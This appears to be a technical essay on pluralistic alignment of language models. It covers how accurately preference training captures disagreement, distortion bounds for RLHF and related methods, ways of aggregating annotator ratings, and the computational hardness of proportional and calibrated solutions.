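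Anthropic's test conflicts more directly with accuracy. Its grader checks whether the evidence in both answers is similarly strong. That makes sense for healthcare policy, but an accurate model should fail if one request asks for evidence that the climate is changing and the other for evidence that it is not. Anthropic's guidelines for Claude avoid this problem by asking for several perspectives only where empirical or moral consensus is lacking, and by requiring factual accuracy on every topic. The test's score, however, does not measure accuracy. Anthropic has since reported that Claude Opus 4.8 is substantially more likely than Opus 4.7 to acknowledge opposing perspectives in political discussions. This is probably an improvement in answers about carbon taxes, but it could be false balance in answers about whether the climate is changing.

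## Accuracy in learning what people prefer

Preference accuracy means that what a model learns in training about people's preferences matches what they prefer. A model can get every fact about assisted dying right and still misjudge what its users want from an answer. Training can get preferences wrong because there is too little data, which a developer can fix by collecting more, or because that kind of data lacks the necessary information, in which case collecting more of it doesn't help.

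### Many populations behind one vote share

Suppose again that 60 per cent of comparisons favour the answer that supports an assisted dying law. At least three different populations could produce this result. In a divided population, 60 per cent of people always choose the supporting answer and the rest always choose the opposing one. In a wavering population, everyone chooses the supporting answer six times out of ten. In an indifferent population, 20 per cent firmly prefer the supporting answer, while the other 80 per cent have no preference and pick at random because the form requires an answer.

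If each person supplies one unlabelled comparison, the data look the same in all three cases, and more comparisons would only confirm the 60 per cent figure. But the populations need different policies. A model that always supported the law would give 40 per cent of the divided population a position they reject, while nobody in the indifferent population would mind.

Statisticians call a quantity non-identifiable if different values of it would produce the same data. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, separate three quantities: the overall direction of preference, the amount of persistent disagreement, and the share of responses that are really neither one option nor the other. They prove that anonymous forced choices identify only the direction. Asking the same person twice identifies persistent disagreement, and letting people abstain identifies the share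 with no real preference:

| Population | Choose the supporting answer once | Choose it both times | Abstain if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divided | 60% | 60% | 0% |
| Wavering | 60% | 36% | 0% |
| Indifferent | 60% | 40% | 80% |

Saravanan and colleagues checked their theory on synthetic data that fit its assumptions. Real people may remember their first answer and repeat it to be consistent, which would make individual wavering look like disagreement between people.

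### The cost in average utility

Pooled comparisons also hide how strongly people feel. Gölz and colleagues measure the cost of this with distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility that a method delivers:

$$\text{distortion} = \max_{\text{populations}} \; \frac{\text{best achievable average utility}}{\text{average utility of the method's policy}}.$$

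A distortion of 1 is perfect, while a distortion of 2 means that for some population the method achieves half the possible value. The definition assumes an unlimited number of comparisons, so none of the loss comes from having too few. As before, each person assigns every answer a value between 0 and 1 and has their own Bradley-Terry model with consistency $\beta$.

If each person supplies one comparison and there are many candidate answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

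$$\frac{\beta}{2} \cdot \frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}.$$

At $\beta = 5$ this is $2.5 \times 1.0136$, or about 2.53, so in the worst case even the best method delivers just under 40 per cent of the achievable average utility.

A simple example reproduces this result. Suppose there are a hundred candidate answers. For 20 per cent of users, one special answer is worth 1 and the others are worth nothing. For the other 80 per cent, the special answer is worth nothing and each of the others is worth 0.1. The special answer has an average utility of 0.2, compared with 0.08 for any other. At $\beta = 5$, its supporters choose it 99 per cent of the time, and everyone else still chooses it 38 per cent of the time because they only slightly prefer the alternative. It therefore wins about half of its comparisons, and would win exactly half if the minority were very slightly smaller. The other answers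 also tie with each other, since every user values them equally. With all hundred answers tied, a method can find the special answer only by luck, and will usually pick one with 40 per cent of its average utility.

This happens because the Bradley-Terry curve flattens out. A utility difference of 0.1 raises the chance of winning 12 percentage points above even, while a difference ten times as large raises it 49 points, only about four times as much. Many weak preferences can therefore cancel out a few strong ones that add up to more utility. If the curve were a straight line, win rates would exactly reflect differences in average utility.

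The bound gets worse as people become more consistent:

| $\beta$ | Chance of choosing an ideal answer over a worthless one | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Share of achievable utility in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 92% |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 76% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 39% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 20% |

Consistent people make fewer of the mistakes that reveal how strongly they feel. Gölz and colleagues think a plausible value is about 4.6, at which people choose the worst possible answer over the best in 1 per cent of comparisons. This gives a bound of 2.34, which they consider quite reasonable for a worst case.

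### How the training methods compare

Nash learning from human feedback, the method related to maximal lotteries, guarantees exactly this bound, so no method has a better guarantee. The proof is short. Let $U$ be average utility, $L$ the slope of the Bradley-Terry curve at its steepest point, and $\ell$ its average slope between no difference in utility and the largest possible one. For any answers $x$ and $y$, the share of people who choose $x$ satisfies

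$$P(x \succ y) - \tfrac{1}{2} \;\le\; \beta\,\big(L\,U(x) - \ell\,U(y)\big).$$

The Nash policy wins at least half the time on average against every policy within the divergence limit, including the one with the highest average utility. The left side is therefore at least zero, so $U(\text{best})/U(\text{Nash})$ is at most $L/\ell$, which equals the bound.

The guarantee for ordinary preference training is weaker. When the penalty doesn't bind, training follows the Borda rule. The proof then has to use this kind of inequality twice, which squares the bound and gives a guarantee of 6.42 at $\beta = 5$. The true distortion lies between 2.53 and 6.42.

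With a binding penalty, ordinary training can do much worse. Suppose 97.5 per cent of users value an explanation with a diagram at 1, a plain explanation at 0.2 and an explanation in verse at 0. The other 2.5 per cent value verse at 1 and the other two at 0. In 999 of every 1,000 comparisons that involve a plain or verse explanation, the alternative is a diagram. Plain text beats the diagram 3.0 per cent of the time, while verse beats it 3.1 per cent of the time because of the few users who value verse. The reward model therefore scores verse above plain text, although 71 per cent of people would choose plain text over verse. If the starting model almost never draws diagrams, the penalty stops it from learning to draw them, and training pushes it towards verse. The average utility is then 0.025, about an eighth of the 0.195 that plain text would give.

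These numbers are invented, but they follow the construction that Gölz and colleagues use to prove that the distortion of ordinary training can grow exponentially with $\beta$. If the two answers in a comparison are not drawn independently, the distortion has no upper limit. The construction needs a large mismatch between the answers raters compare and the answers the starting model gives. Whether ordinary training can do this badly without such a mismatch is an open question. It matters because a developer can avoid the mismatch by drawing the answers for comparison from the starting model.

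Smaller changes in what raters see can also matter. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) estimated how much different groups valued each option in 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. Changing how often each option appeared in comparisons changed the Borda ranking on 306 questions (20 per cent) and the winner on 136. On a question about buying an electric car, the Borda ranking put first an option that no political group ranked first. People's preferences were the same throughout, so what a model appears to learn about them can partly reflect how the developer chose the pairs.

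"Worst case" here means the least favourable population, and the theorems don't establish how common such populations are. For groups X, Y and Z in the earlier example of assisted dying, ordinary training with a weak penalty favours answer B, which has the highest average utility, so almost no average utility is lost. The example also shows that low distortion is not enough for fairness, since answer B has a utility of only 0.1 for group Z. Gölz and colleagues call high average utility necessary but not sufficient for aligning a model with people who disagree.

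The same theorems apply to public rankings of AI models. Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose between the replies of two anonymous models, fits one Bradley-Terry score per model to everyone's choices. Gölz and colleagues conclude that its top model could be much less useful to the average user than a lower-ranked one. They are especially concerned that the site shows new and highly ranked models more often, because this affects how often users compare each pair of models.

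### What a second answer adds

The lower bound covers every possible method only if each person supplies a single comparison. With two or more comparisons per person, a method could in principle identify the special answer in the hundred-way tie, because the same people would keep choosing it. But Gölz and colleagues prove that the bound still applies to any method that avoids answers that lose every head-to-head vote, including Borda and maximal lotteries. Learning preferences more accurately is therefore not enough to do better than the bound. A developer must also sometimes be willing to pick an answer that a majority would reject in favour of any alternative, so serving people better on average conflicts with majority rule.

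Repeated comparisons from the same user are also hard to get. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) notes that a platform may collect many comparisons without getting several from any one user, and studies how many it would need per user to rank models by average utility.

Shirali and colleagues examine what such information could do for direct alignment, the family of methods that includes DPO. They first prove that with anonymous data no method can learn even the order of the answers by average reward, whatever continuous curve links rewards to choices. DPO in effect assumes that the average of people's choice probabilities equals the choice probability of an average person. A better approximation adds a term for how much people differ:

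$$\mathbb{E}_u[\sigma(\Delta_u)] \;\approx\; \sigma(\bar\Delta) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma''(\bar\Delta)\,\mathrm{Var}_u(\Delta_u).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the Bradley-Terry curve, $\Delta_u$ is the difference in reward between two answers for a person of type $u$, and $\bar\Delta$ is its average. One can estimate the variance from pairs of comparisons by the same person, but not from anonymous comparisons. The two comparisons can concern different questions, because a model trained on many such pairs can estimate how often one person would give the same answer twice. In a small simulation with 40 prompts and three types of user, DPO favoured a middling answer over those with the highest average reward, and the correction moved the policy towards the latter.

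More information makes an exact method possible, but it wastes data. Suppose one person of each type judges every pair of answers. The odds that all of them prefer $y$, rather than all preferring $x$, are

$$\frac{\prod_u \sigma(\Delta_u)}{\prod_u \sigma(-\Delta_u)} = e^{\sum_u \Delta_u}.$$

Unanimous judgements reveal the sum, and so the average, of everyone's reward differences. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types of user, any direct method that reliably finds the best policy must discard every judgement that isn't unanimous. If ten types each had an even chance of preferring either answer, they would all agree in only one of every 512 comparisons, so the method would have the least data on the most contested questions.

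The team tested this method on Llama-3-8B with three types of simulated user, who preferred long, short and medium-length replies. The method raised agreement with the true average reward from 67.4 to 71.7 per cent for directly trained policies, and from 89.6 to 93.9 per cent for reward models. However, the researchers redrew the simulated judgements for each pair until all three agreed. The method therefore used more judgements than its rival and didn't have to discard any examples, advantages that a developer working with real people would not have.

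Shirali and colleagues consider it more practical to train a reward model for each type, average the models' scores and use the averages to relabel the data. This method uses every judgement, but the developer must know each rater's type and train and store more models. They also prove that, under weak conditions, pairwise comparisons can determine a shared objective only if it is a weighted average of the types' rewards. This rules out maximin because comparisons don't determine the zero point of each group's reward scale, which was also the problem with MaxMin-RLHF. A developer who wants to protect the worst-off group therefore needs another kind of data, such as ratings that are comparable between people.

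### How many people to ask

Ratings reveal more than comparisons, but a developer still needs enough of them. Suppose a developer wants to know the average rating, from 0 to 1, that users would give an answer on assisted dying. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, limits the chance that the average from $n$ randomly chosen people is wrong by $\epsilon$ or more:

$$P(\text{error} \ge \epsilon) \le 2e^{-2n\epsilon^2}.$$

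For an error below 0.01 with 99.9 per cent confidence, the right side must be at most 0.001, which gives

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 2000}{2 \times 0.01^2} \approx 38{,}000.$$

The formula doesn't include population size, so 38,000 people are enough for either a country of ten million or ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users.

Fairness to more groups requires either more data or less accuracy. Measuring 100 groups separately with the same precision takes 38,000 people from each, or 3.8 million in total. If the developer wants 99.9 per cent confidence that all 100 averages are this precise at once, the total rises to about 6.1 million. This is still below the 10 to 100 million samples cited as necessary in one argument against meeting all the goals together. A developer who has only 38,000 ratings and divides them among 100 groups gets 380 per group, and the possible error grows from 0.01 to 0.1, which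 is as large as the entire value of answer B to group Z.

The number of people needed depends heavily on the precision required. An error of 0.05 takes about 1,500 people per group, or 152,000 for 100 groups that share no raters. Sharing raters reduces the total. If the 100 groups consist of ten equal categories for each of ten attributes, such as age and income, each person belongs to ten groups, and 380,000 people could cover them all with an error of 0.01. Hoeffding's inequality assumes the most spread-out ratings possible, so groups whose members largely agree need fewer people.

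The calculation also makes the task look easier than it is because it assumes a random sample and covers only one answer. Recruiting more volunteers does not correct the bias caused by who chooses to volunteer. For each new answer, a developer has to repeat the work or rely on a model to generalise from the ratings already collected.

### Keeping the disagreement in training

Developers often have several ratings of the same response and reduce them to one label, which discards information they have already paid for. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested the effects of this in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, each of whom rated five responses on toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, for a total of 27,375 ratings. All the prompts concerned gender,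 and a small uncensored model wrote the responses, sometimes under instructions to answer as a believer in patriarchy or as an empathetic person. Each of the 1,761 responses had about three raters, who gave differing ratings 85 per cent of the time.

The researchers found these statistically significant differences between groups, after accounting for the other characteristics they recorded:

| Raters | Compared with | Quality | Odds of a higher rating |
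|---|---|---|---|
| Men | Women | Toxicity | 18% lower |
| Men | Women | Stereotypical bias | 21% lower |
| Conservatives | Liberals | Sensitivity | 28% higher |
| Conservatives | Liberals | Emotional awareness | 27% higher |
| Black | White | Sensitivity | 58% higher |
| Black | White | Emotional awareness | 44% higher |
| Aged 51–60 | Aged 18–30 | Helpfulness | 41% lower |

Ali and colleagues write that men rated responses as 18 per cent less toxic than women did, but their percentages are changes in odds, so the gaps are smaller than they sound. If half of women agreed that a response was toxic, about 45 per cent of men would. Germans and Americans did not differ significantly in their ratings of any of the five qualities.

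The team then used DPO to train seven uncensored models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on the ratings, and GPT-4o-mini scored the toxicity of their replies from 0 to 1. The table shows the average change from the untrained models:

| Ratings used in training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating, 5-point scale | −0.242 |
| Every rating, 3-point scale | −0.225 |
| Every rating, 2-point scale | −0.198 |
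| Average rating of each response | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| One rater per response | −0.146 |
| Only responses on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53 per cent more than majority voting did, and the 5-point scale reduced it about 22 per cent more than the 2-point scale. The researchers conclude that disagreement contains useful information and that including more perspectives improves safety rather than reducing it.

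Keeping every rating also meant more training data, however. There were 5,475 toxicity ratings but only 1,761 responses, so majority voting left about a third as many labels, though the paper does not report how many training examples each method produced. Averaging also leaves one label per response, yet it achieved most of the gain over majority voting, so the quantity of data probably explains little of the 53 per cent difference. A likelier explanation is that an average preserves some of the strength of a minority's objection, which a majority vote discards. The weak result for unanimous ratings is less informative, since only about 260 responses would have qualified.

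The comparison of scales has a similar problem. To create the 2-point scale, the researchers dropped all neutral ratings, so the models trained on it had less data. Models trained on the 3-point scale, which kept the neutral ratings, came much closer to the 5-point result. The researchers produced both shorter scales by converting the original 5-point ratings, so nobody rated responses on them directly.

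A more basic difficulty is that a model can become less toxic without learning its raters' preferences more accurately. GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models' replies by its own standard, and the experiment did not test whether the raters preferred those replies. This matters most when groups have different standards. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings, and models trained on White raters' ratings scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black raters' ratings. Training on women's ratings lowered toxicity by 0.035 more than training on men's. A conservative or Black rater might have scored the models differently, so the results show that the choice of raters changes a model, but they do not establish which model is better.

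Training for both low toxicity and emotional awareness reduced toxicity by 0.159, less than the 0.243 reduction when low toxicity was the only goal. It improved emotional awareness by 0.084, but not significantly more than training for either goal alone. The prompts covered a narrow range and the models were small and had no safety training, so it is uncertain whether any of these effects would be as large in a commercial chatbot.

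### Carrying opinions over to new questions

No developer can survey people about every question, so how accurately a model learns people's preferences depends on how well it generalises. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on 70 per cent of a set of 1,506 Pew survey questions, with the aim that it would give each answer as often as Americans did. Jo measured Wasserstein distance, which reflects how much probability has to move along the answer scale, and how far, to turn the model's distribution into the human one.

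The average distance was 0.22 before training. Afterwards it was 0.12 on the training questions and 0.13 on questions the model had not seen, so most of the improvement carried over. Making the original model's answers more random, with one setting for all questions, reduced the distance to 0.17. About half of the improvement on new questions could therefore have come from more random answers rather than from learning about people.

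Open-ended questions were harder. Jo used questions from the game show *Family Feud*, such as what people read besides books. On new questions, training reduced total variation distance only from about 0.74 to 0.67, and for a fifth of them the trained model still produced no answer that people had given.

Training carried over better between closely related topics, such as politics and trust in institutions. The model trained on *Family Feud* also unexpectedly lost some of its ability to write creatively. These results come from one very small model. They also concern the public as a whole, so a good match could still hide errors about particular groups. A developer who trains a model on surveys about politics would still need to ask people about religion or assisted dying to find out whether the model had learned their views on those subjects.

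## Computational tractability

A developer who knew everyone's preferences exactly would still have to compute a fair policy from them. Some exact forms of fairness take so much computation that no known method can guarantee them for problems of every size. Approximate versions often take little computation, but their errors leave some people treated less fairly than they would be under the exact version.

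### Measures of difficulty

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps is at most some fixed power of the input size. Comparing every pair of answers takes polynomial time, with 45 pairs for ten answers and 190 for twenty. Trying every ranking takes longer than polynomial time, with 3.6 million possible rankings for ten answers and 2.4 billion billion for twenty.

For problems in the class NP, a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, even if finding one takes far longer. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe no such algorithm exists, but this conjecture, written P ≠ NP, is unproven. For problems in the class coNP, a computer can check a proof that the answer is "no", such as a counterexample, in polynomial time. The coNP-complete problems are the hardest in that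 class.

Two other measures concern information. Sample complexity is the amount of data a method needs to reach a given accuracy with a given confidence, such as the 38,000 ratings needed to keep the error in one average below 0.01. Communication complexity is the number of bits that people and machines must exchange, regardless of how fast they compute.

Most hardness results describe the worst case. If P ≠ NP, every polynomial-time algorithm for an NP-hard problem fails on some inputs, but those inputs may be rare. Finding the shortest delivery route is NP-hard, yet courier firms routinely find good routes. Hardness also concerns how the work grows with the size of the input, so a computer can often solve small cases by trying every possibility. A polynomial-time algorithm can also be too slow to use. If the number of steps grows with the tenth power of the input size, doubling the input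 multiplies the work by about a thousand.

### Matching a split with several reward functions

Pairwise calibration is a precise version of the idea that training should preserve disagreement. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, replace the single reward model with a set of reward functions $r_1, \dots, r_k$, whose weights $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_k$ add up to 1. For a given prompt, the share of the set that prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ is

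$$\hat p(y_1, y_2) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \alpha_j \, \mathbf{1}[r_j(y_1) > r_j(y_2)],$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Let $p^*(y_1, y_2)$ be the share of people with the same preference. The set is $\varepsilon$-pairwise calibrated if

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat p - p^*)^2\big] \le \varepsilon,$$

averaged over prompts and over pairs of answers that the starting model gives. The set is perfectly calibrated if the error is zero.

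The developer then trains one policy for each reward function. The system can show the policies' answers side by side (Overton pluralism), use the policy that best fits a user's stated perspective (steerable pluralism), or pick a policy at random according to the weights (distributional pluralism).

The smallest interesting case has three people and three answers. One person ranks them P, Q, R, another ranks them Q, R, P, and the last ranks them R, P, Q. P beats Q, Q beats R and R beats P, each with two-thirds of the vote. A single reward function puts the answers in a consistent order, so it can side with the majority in at most two of these contests. There it gives the winner a share of 1 instead of 2/3, for a squared error of 1/9. In the remaining contest it gives the winner a share of 0, for a squared error of 4/9. The average is

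$$\tfrac{1}{3}\left(\tfrac{1}{9} + \tfrac{1}{9} + \tfrac{4}{9}\right) = \tfrac{2}{9}.$$

Three functions, one for each person, have no error:

| Set of reward functions | P over Q | Q over R | R over P | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One: P, Q, R | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2/9 |
| Best two: P, Q, R (weight 5/9) and R, Q, P (weight 4/9) | 5/9 | 5/9 | 4/9 | 2/81 |
| Three: one for each person, with equal weights | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0 |

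Adding a second function cuts the error to a ninth, but the resulting set includes the ranking R, Q, P, which none of the three people holds. A set of functions can therefore match the votes well while containing a viewpoint that nobody holds.

Even with perfect calibration, pairwise votes do not show how many people like each answer best. In the earlier example of assisted dying, 51 per cent of users rank the answers A, B, C, 30 per cent rank them B, C, A, and 19 per cent rank them C, B, A. Every pairwise vote would have the same result in a population where 32 per cent rank them A, B, C, 30 per cent B, C, A, 19 per cent B, A, C, and 19 per cent C, A, B. Yet answer A is the favourite of 51 per cent of the first population and 32 per cent of the second. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that anonymous comparisons cannot identify the true mix of viewpoints, and aim only to find a set that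 matches the votes. To learn how many people favour each answer, a developer would have to ask for rankings or favourites.

### What the theorems guarantee

Finding a perfectly calibrated set of functions is NP-hard, even with only one prompt and exact vote shares for every pair of answers. For $m$ answers, a perfect set with at most $m(m-1)/2 + 1$ functions always exists, which is 46 functions for ten answers and 191 for twenty. The difficulty comes from searching all the possible rankings for such a set, not from its size.

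The three-answer cycle illustrates why. Each person can agree with at most two of the three majorities, so the three winning shares cannot add up to more than 2. Three shares of two-thirds reach that limit, so no population could produce three shares of 70 per cent. With more answers, there are more conditions of this kind, and they interact. Halpern and colleagues prove that a fast way to find perfect sets would also solve the classic NP-hard problem of ordering the points of a network so that as few arrows as possible point backwards.

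A computer could list all 3.6 million rankings of ten answers and search for suitable weights, but it could not list all the rankings of twenty. The theorem therefore matters little to a developer who compares a few prepared answers to one question, and more to one who wants exact calibration over everything a model might write.

If the developer accepts some error, a small set is enough. Halpern and colleagues prove that a set of $1/(4\varepsilon)$ functions, rounded up, can always achieve an error of at most $\varepsilon$. The proof picks $k$ people at random and gives each person's reward function equal weight. For any pair of answers, the expected squared error is then

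$$\frac{p^*(1-p^*)}{k} \le \frac{1}{4k}.$$

At least one choice of $k$ people must do as well as the average choice. The square root of $\varepsilon$ translates the error into percentage points:

| Mean squared error | Typical gap in vote share | Functions that suffice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10 points | 25 |
| 0.0025 | 5 points | 100 |
| 0.0001 | 1 point | 2,500 |

The number of functions needed doesn't depend on how many people, prompts or answers there are, so 25 functions would be enough for a town or for all of ChatGPT's users. But the theorem guarantees only that such a set exists. A developer cannot carry out the procedure in the proof, because nobody observes a person's complete reward function.

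A set that matches the population might also include functions that would endorse answers most people strongly reject. Halpern and colleagues score each function by how often it disagrees with a randomly chosen person about a random pair of answers. They treat a function as an outlier if its score exceeds $\beta$ times the lowest achievable score, plus a margin of $(\beta+1)\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. For any $\beta \ge 2$, outliers hold at most $1/(\beta-1)$ of the weight, and the developer can remove them all and still have an error of at most

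$$\left(\sqrt{\varepsilon} + \frac{1}{\beta-1}\right)^2.$$

If the original set is perfect and $\beta$ is 11, removing the outliers raises the error to at most 0.01. If $\beta$ is 5, the error is at most 0.0625, which corresponds to a typical gap of 25 percentage points.

The guarantee is useful only where people mostly agree. In the three-answer cycle, even the best function disagrees with a random person 44 per cent of the time, so no function could disagree five times as often. On assisted dying, the ranking of group Z (19 per cent of users) disagrees with a random user in 61 per cent of comparisons, compared with 39 per cent for the ranking of group X (51 per cent of users). Because 61 is less than twice 39, group Z doesn't count as an outlier even at $\beta = 2$. This is reassuring for minorities on contested questions, but it also means the theorem doesn't help a developer decide which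 contested views are too extreme to include.

The last theorem, on sample complexity, bounds the gap between a set's error on the training data and its error on new comparisons, apart from a constant caused by having few annotators per comparison. The data needed grow roughly in proportion to the number of functions and the complexity of each one, so the requirement is polynomial but can still be huge. If each function is a weighted sum of 4,096 features of an answer and the set contains four functions, the developer would need about 27 billion comparisons to push the main term of the bound below 0.05. The bound is a sufficient condition, so real training may need far less data, but current datasets are too small for developers to rely on this guarantee.

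### Building a set stage by stage

In practice, Halpern and colleagues train the reward functions one at a time. They fit the first to the observed vote shares instead of to a majority label, then use the set's remaining error to train the next. If 70 per cent of annotators prefer one answer and the first function prefers it too, the set gives that answer a share of 100 per cent, 30 points too many. This error pushes the next function towards the other answer. After training each new function, the researchers recalculate the weights on all the functions to minimise the total error. The method is not guaranteed to find the best set, but training time grows only in proportion to the number of functions.

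They trained eight functions, starting from Llama-3-8B, on each of four datasets:

| Dataset | Comparisons | Average annotators per comparison | Average share siding with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 9,413 | 4.0 | 63% |
| HelpSteer2 | 21,000 | 3.5 | 74% |
| PersonalLLM | 263,256 | 10 | 76% |
| Reddit TL;DR | 3,217 | 7.6 | 84% |

The "annotators" in PersonalLLM are other reward models, while those in the other datasets are people. On held-out prompts, sets of two to four functions often already had a lower calibration error than any single function could achieve. The gains tapered off at around six functions.

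This is evidence that small sets can work, but the single function is a weak baseline because it has to give each answer a share of either 0 or 1. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model also yields probabilities. In the three-answer cycle, it would give all the answers the same score and predict an even split in each contest. Its error would be 1/36, an eighth of the 2/9 that a single function gets when only its ranking counts. Halpern and colleagues count only the ranking because a policy trained with a weak penalty follows the order of the scores and ignores how close they are. But the experiment doesn't show that a set predicts vote shares better than one model whose probabilities the developer keeps.

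The functions in each set ranked answers differently, most of all outside the Reddit data. For a few hand-picked prompts, the researchers listed the answer that each of five functions ranked highest. For a question about whether the Bible is based on facts, all five answers were cautious and neutral, differing in tone, length and emphasis. The sets may therefore have captured more disagreement about style than about the question itself. Halpern and colleagues think a neutral answer, or sometimes a refusal, is often safer than a calibrated one on highly contested issues, so they don't recommend their method for every such question.

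### Checking and finding a proportional list

Proportional representation raises similar problems. Suppose people approve or disapprove of each candidate answer, and a developer wants a list in the core, meaning that no group could use its share of the places for a set of answers that all its members prefer to the list. One successful objection proves that a list is outside the core, but to prove that it is inside, the developer may have to rule out every possible objection. For the town's list of ten budget statements, there are more possible objections than possible shortlists.

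Checking whether a committee is in the core is coNP-complete, according to earlier proofs reviewed in *The Core of Approval-Based Committee Elections with Few Seats* (Peters, 2025). The problem stays hard even if each person approves of at most six candidates and each candidate has at most two supporters. Approximating how close a committee comes to failing the core condition is also hard beyond a certain precision.

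Nobody knows whether a core list always exists for approval votes. Researchers posed the question in 2016, and until recently the only general proof covered lists of up to three places. Peters extended it to lists of up to eight places, and to any list drawn from at most 15 candidates, for any number of voters. If people can score the candidates instead of only approving them, a core list may not exist.

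Berker, Tewolde and colleagues (2025), in *On the Edge of Core (Non-)Emptiness*, searched over every possible pattern of votes for one with no core list and found none with up to seven candidates. Exact search quickly becomes impractical as the numbers of candidates and places grow. With seven candidates and three places, the search took up to two and a half hours on a laptop, but with eight candidates and four places it was unfinished after 72 hours. By their formula, the number of yes-or-no variables rises from about 2,200 in the first case to 11,300 in the second, and would reach about 505 million for 16 candidates and eight places.

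In the cases Berker and colleagues solved, every electorate had some list of $k$ places against which every objection fell short by at least $1/(k(k+1))$ of the voters, or one-twelfth for three places, and the least favourable electorates allowed no larger shortfall. If this minimum held for lists of every length, a core list would always exist. They proved that the shortfall can be this small, but not that it can never be smaller.

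The newest results limit the number of voters instead. Goel, Jiang and Zhou (2026), in *Nash Core in Multiwinner Election*, proved that a core list exists whenever there are at most eight equally weighted voters. They also report a 2026 proof by Becker and others that covers seven voters with any weights. The seven-voter result can apply even to a chatbot with many users, because each weighted voter can stand for a whole group with identical approvals. It covers groups X, Y and Z, for example, whatever their sizes.

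### Guarantees that are quick to compute

A developer who cannot guarantee the core can use a weaker condition called extended justified representation. For example, if a group is large enough to deserve three places on the list and all its members approve of the same three answers, at least one member must approve of three or more answers on the list. Several voting rules guarantee this, including the Method of Equal Shares, which cities in Poland, Switzerland and the Netherlands already use for participatory budgeting.

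Another rule, Proportional Approval Voting (PAV), gives a list one point for the first answer that a voter approves of, half a point for the second, a third for the third, and so on. In the earlier election with 66, 33 and 1 voters, it picks the proportional committee of a, b and d. Because the points decline, an answer earns more from voters who have few approved answers on the list so far. Finding the list with the highest score is NP-hard, but a simple search can run in polynomial time and keep the rule's proportionality. It swaps one answer at a time and stops when no swap raises the score by enough.

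This search has a stronger guarantee for short lists, because Peters proved that a list of up to seven places is in the core if no single swap can raise its total score. Each improving swap raises the total by at least 1/420 of a point, and the total cannot exceed about 2.6 points per voter, so the search stops after at most about 1,100 swaps per voter. A developer can therefore compute an exact core list of up to seven answers in polynomial time, even though no one knows a tractable way to check whether an arbitrary longer list is in the core.

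The guarantee covers many chatbot replies, because the benchmark of Overton pluralism implied around six views on a typical contested question, and few readers want more than seven. It does not cover the town that wants ten budget statements. For longer lists, the best-scoring PAV list still has an approximate guarantee that no group can use its share of the places to give every member more than twice as many answers they approve of.

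A list in the core can still look unfair. Peters gives an example with three voters and six places. The first voter approves of candidates 1, 2 and 3, the second of 1, 2 and 4, and the third of 5, 6 and 7. PAV can select 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 and 7, which gives the third voter half the places. The first two voters are two-thirds of the electorate and could reasonably claim four places, including one for candidate 4. But they have no valid objection under the core, because the first voter would gain nothing from the change.

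Randomising also makes the problem easier. If answers can be included fractionally, as when a model gives an answer in half of its replies, a core solution always exists and a computer can find one in polynomial time. Goel and colleagues use these fractional solutions to look for ordinary lists. They give each answer a weight, with lower weights for some popular answers, so that a group supporting a popular answer gives up less of its claim to others. If a list and its weights pass a quick test, the list must be in the core. Their search found lists that pass in real voting data, but it is not guaranteed to succeed. They conjecture that such a list always exists, and a proof would settle the open question.

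### The cost of reaching agreement

All of these methods combine preferences that people already hold. If people and AI systems instead have to talk until they agree, the communication itself can become the obstacle. Nayebi (2025) models $N$ agents, some human and some artificial, who have to agree on $M$ objectives. They start with different beliefs, exchange messages and update their estimates. They succeed if their estimates of every objective end up within $\varepsilon$ of one another with probability at least $1-\delta$. In the worst case, the number of bits they must exchange is at least of the order of

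$$M N^2 \log(1/\varepsilon).$$

The bound holds even for perfectly rational agents with unlimited computing power. It grows linearly with the number of objectives and quadratically with the number of agents. Greater precision raises the bound relatively little, because the bound grows only logarithmically as the error shrinks.

"Of the order of" omits a constant, but setting it to 1 gives a sense of scale. A hundred agents with ten objectives and an error of 0.01 would need about 660,000 bits, less than a typical photograph. The 1.2 billion weekly users of ChatGPT would need about $10^{19}$ bits for a single objective, or about a gigabyte per user.

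Nayebi concludes in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* that once the number of agents or objectives is large enough, no amount of computing power or rationality can avoid this overhead. This is correct within the model, but the lower bound is polynomial in both numbers, so it alone doesn't make agreement intractable by the definition used here, though it does show that the overhead scales badly. The overhead becomes exponential if the number of objectives does. A world described by 30 yes-or-no facts has more than a billion possible states, so a separate objective for each would make agreement intractable. People who want a model to reflect "all human values" may be asking for something like this, but fairness on a few hundred contested questions doesn't require it.

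The proof uses a specially constructed function, and easier cases may need far fewer bits. The requirement that everyone agree is also much stronger than anything in preference training. Voting rules are useful because they produce a decision when people still disagree. A developer who wants the average rating of an answer needs about seven bits from each person to record a score to the nearest percentage point, so the total number of bits grows in proportion to the number of people, not its square.

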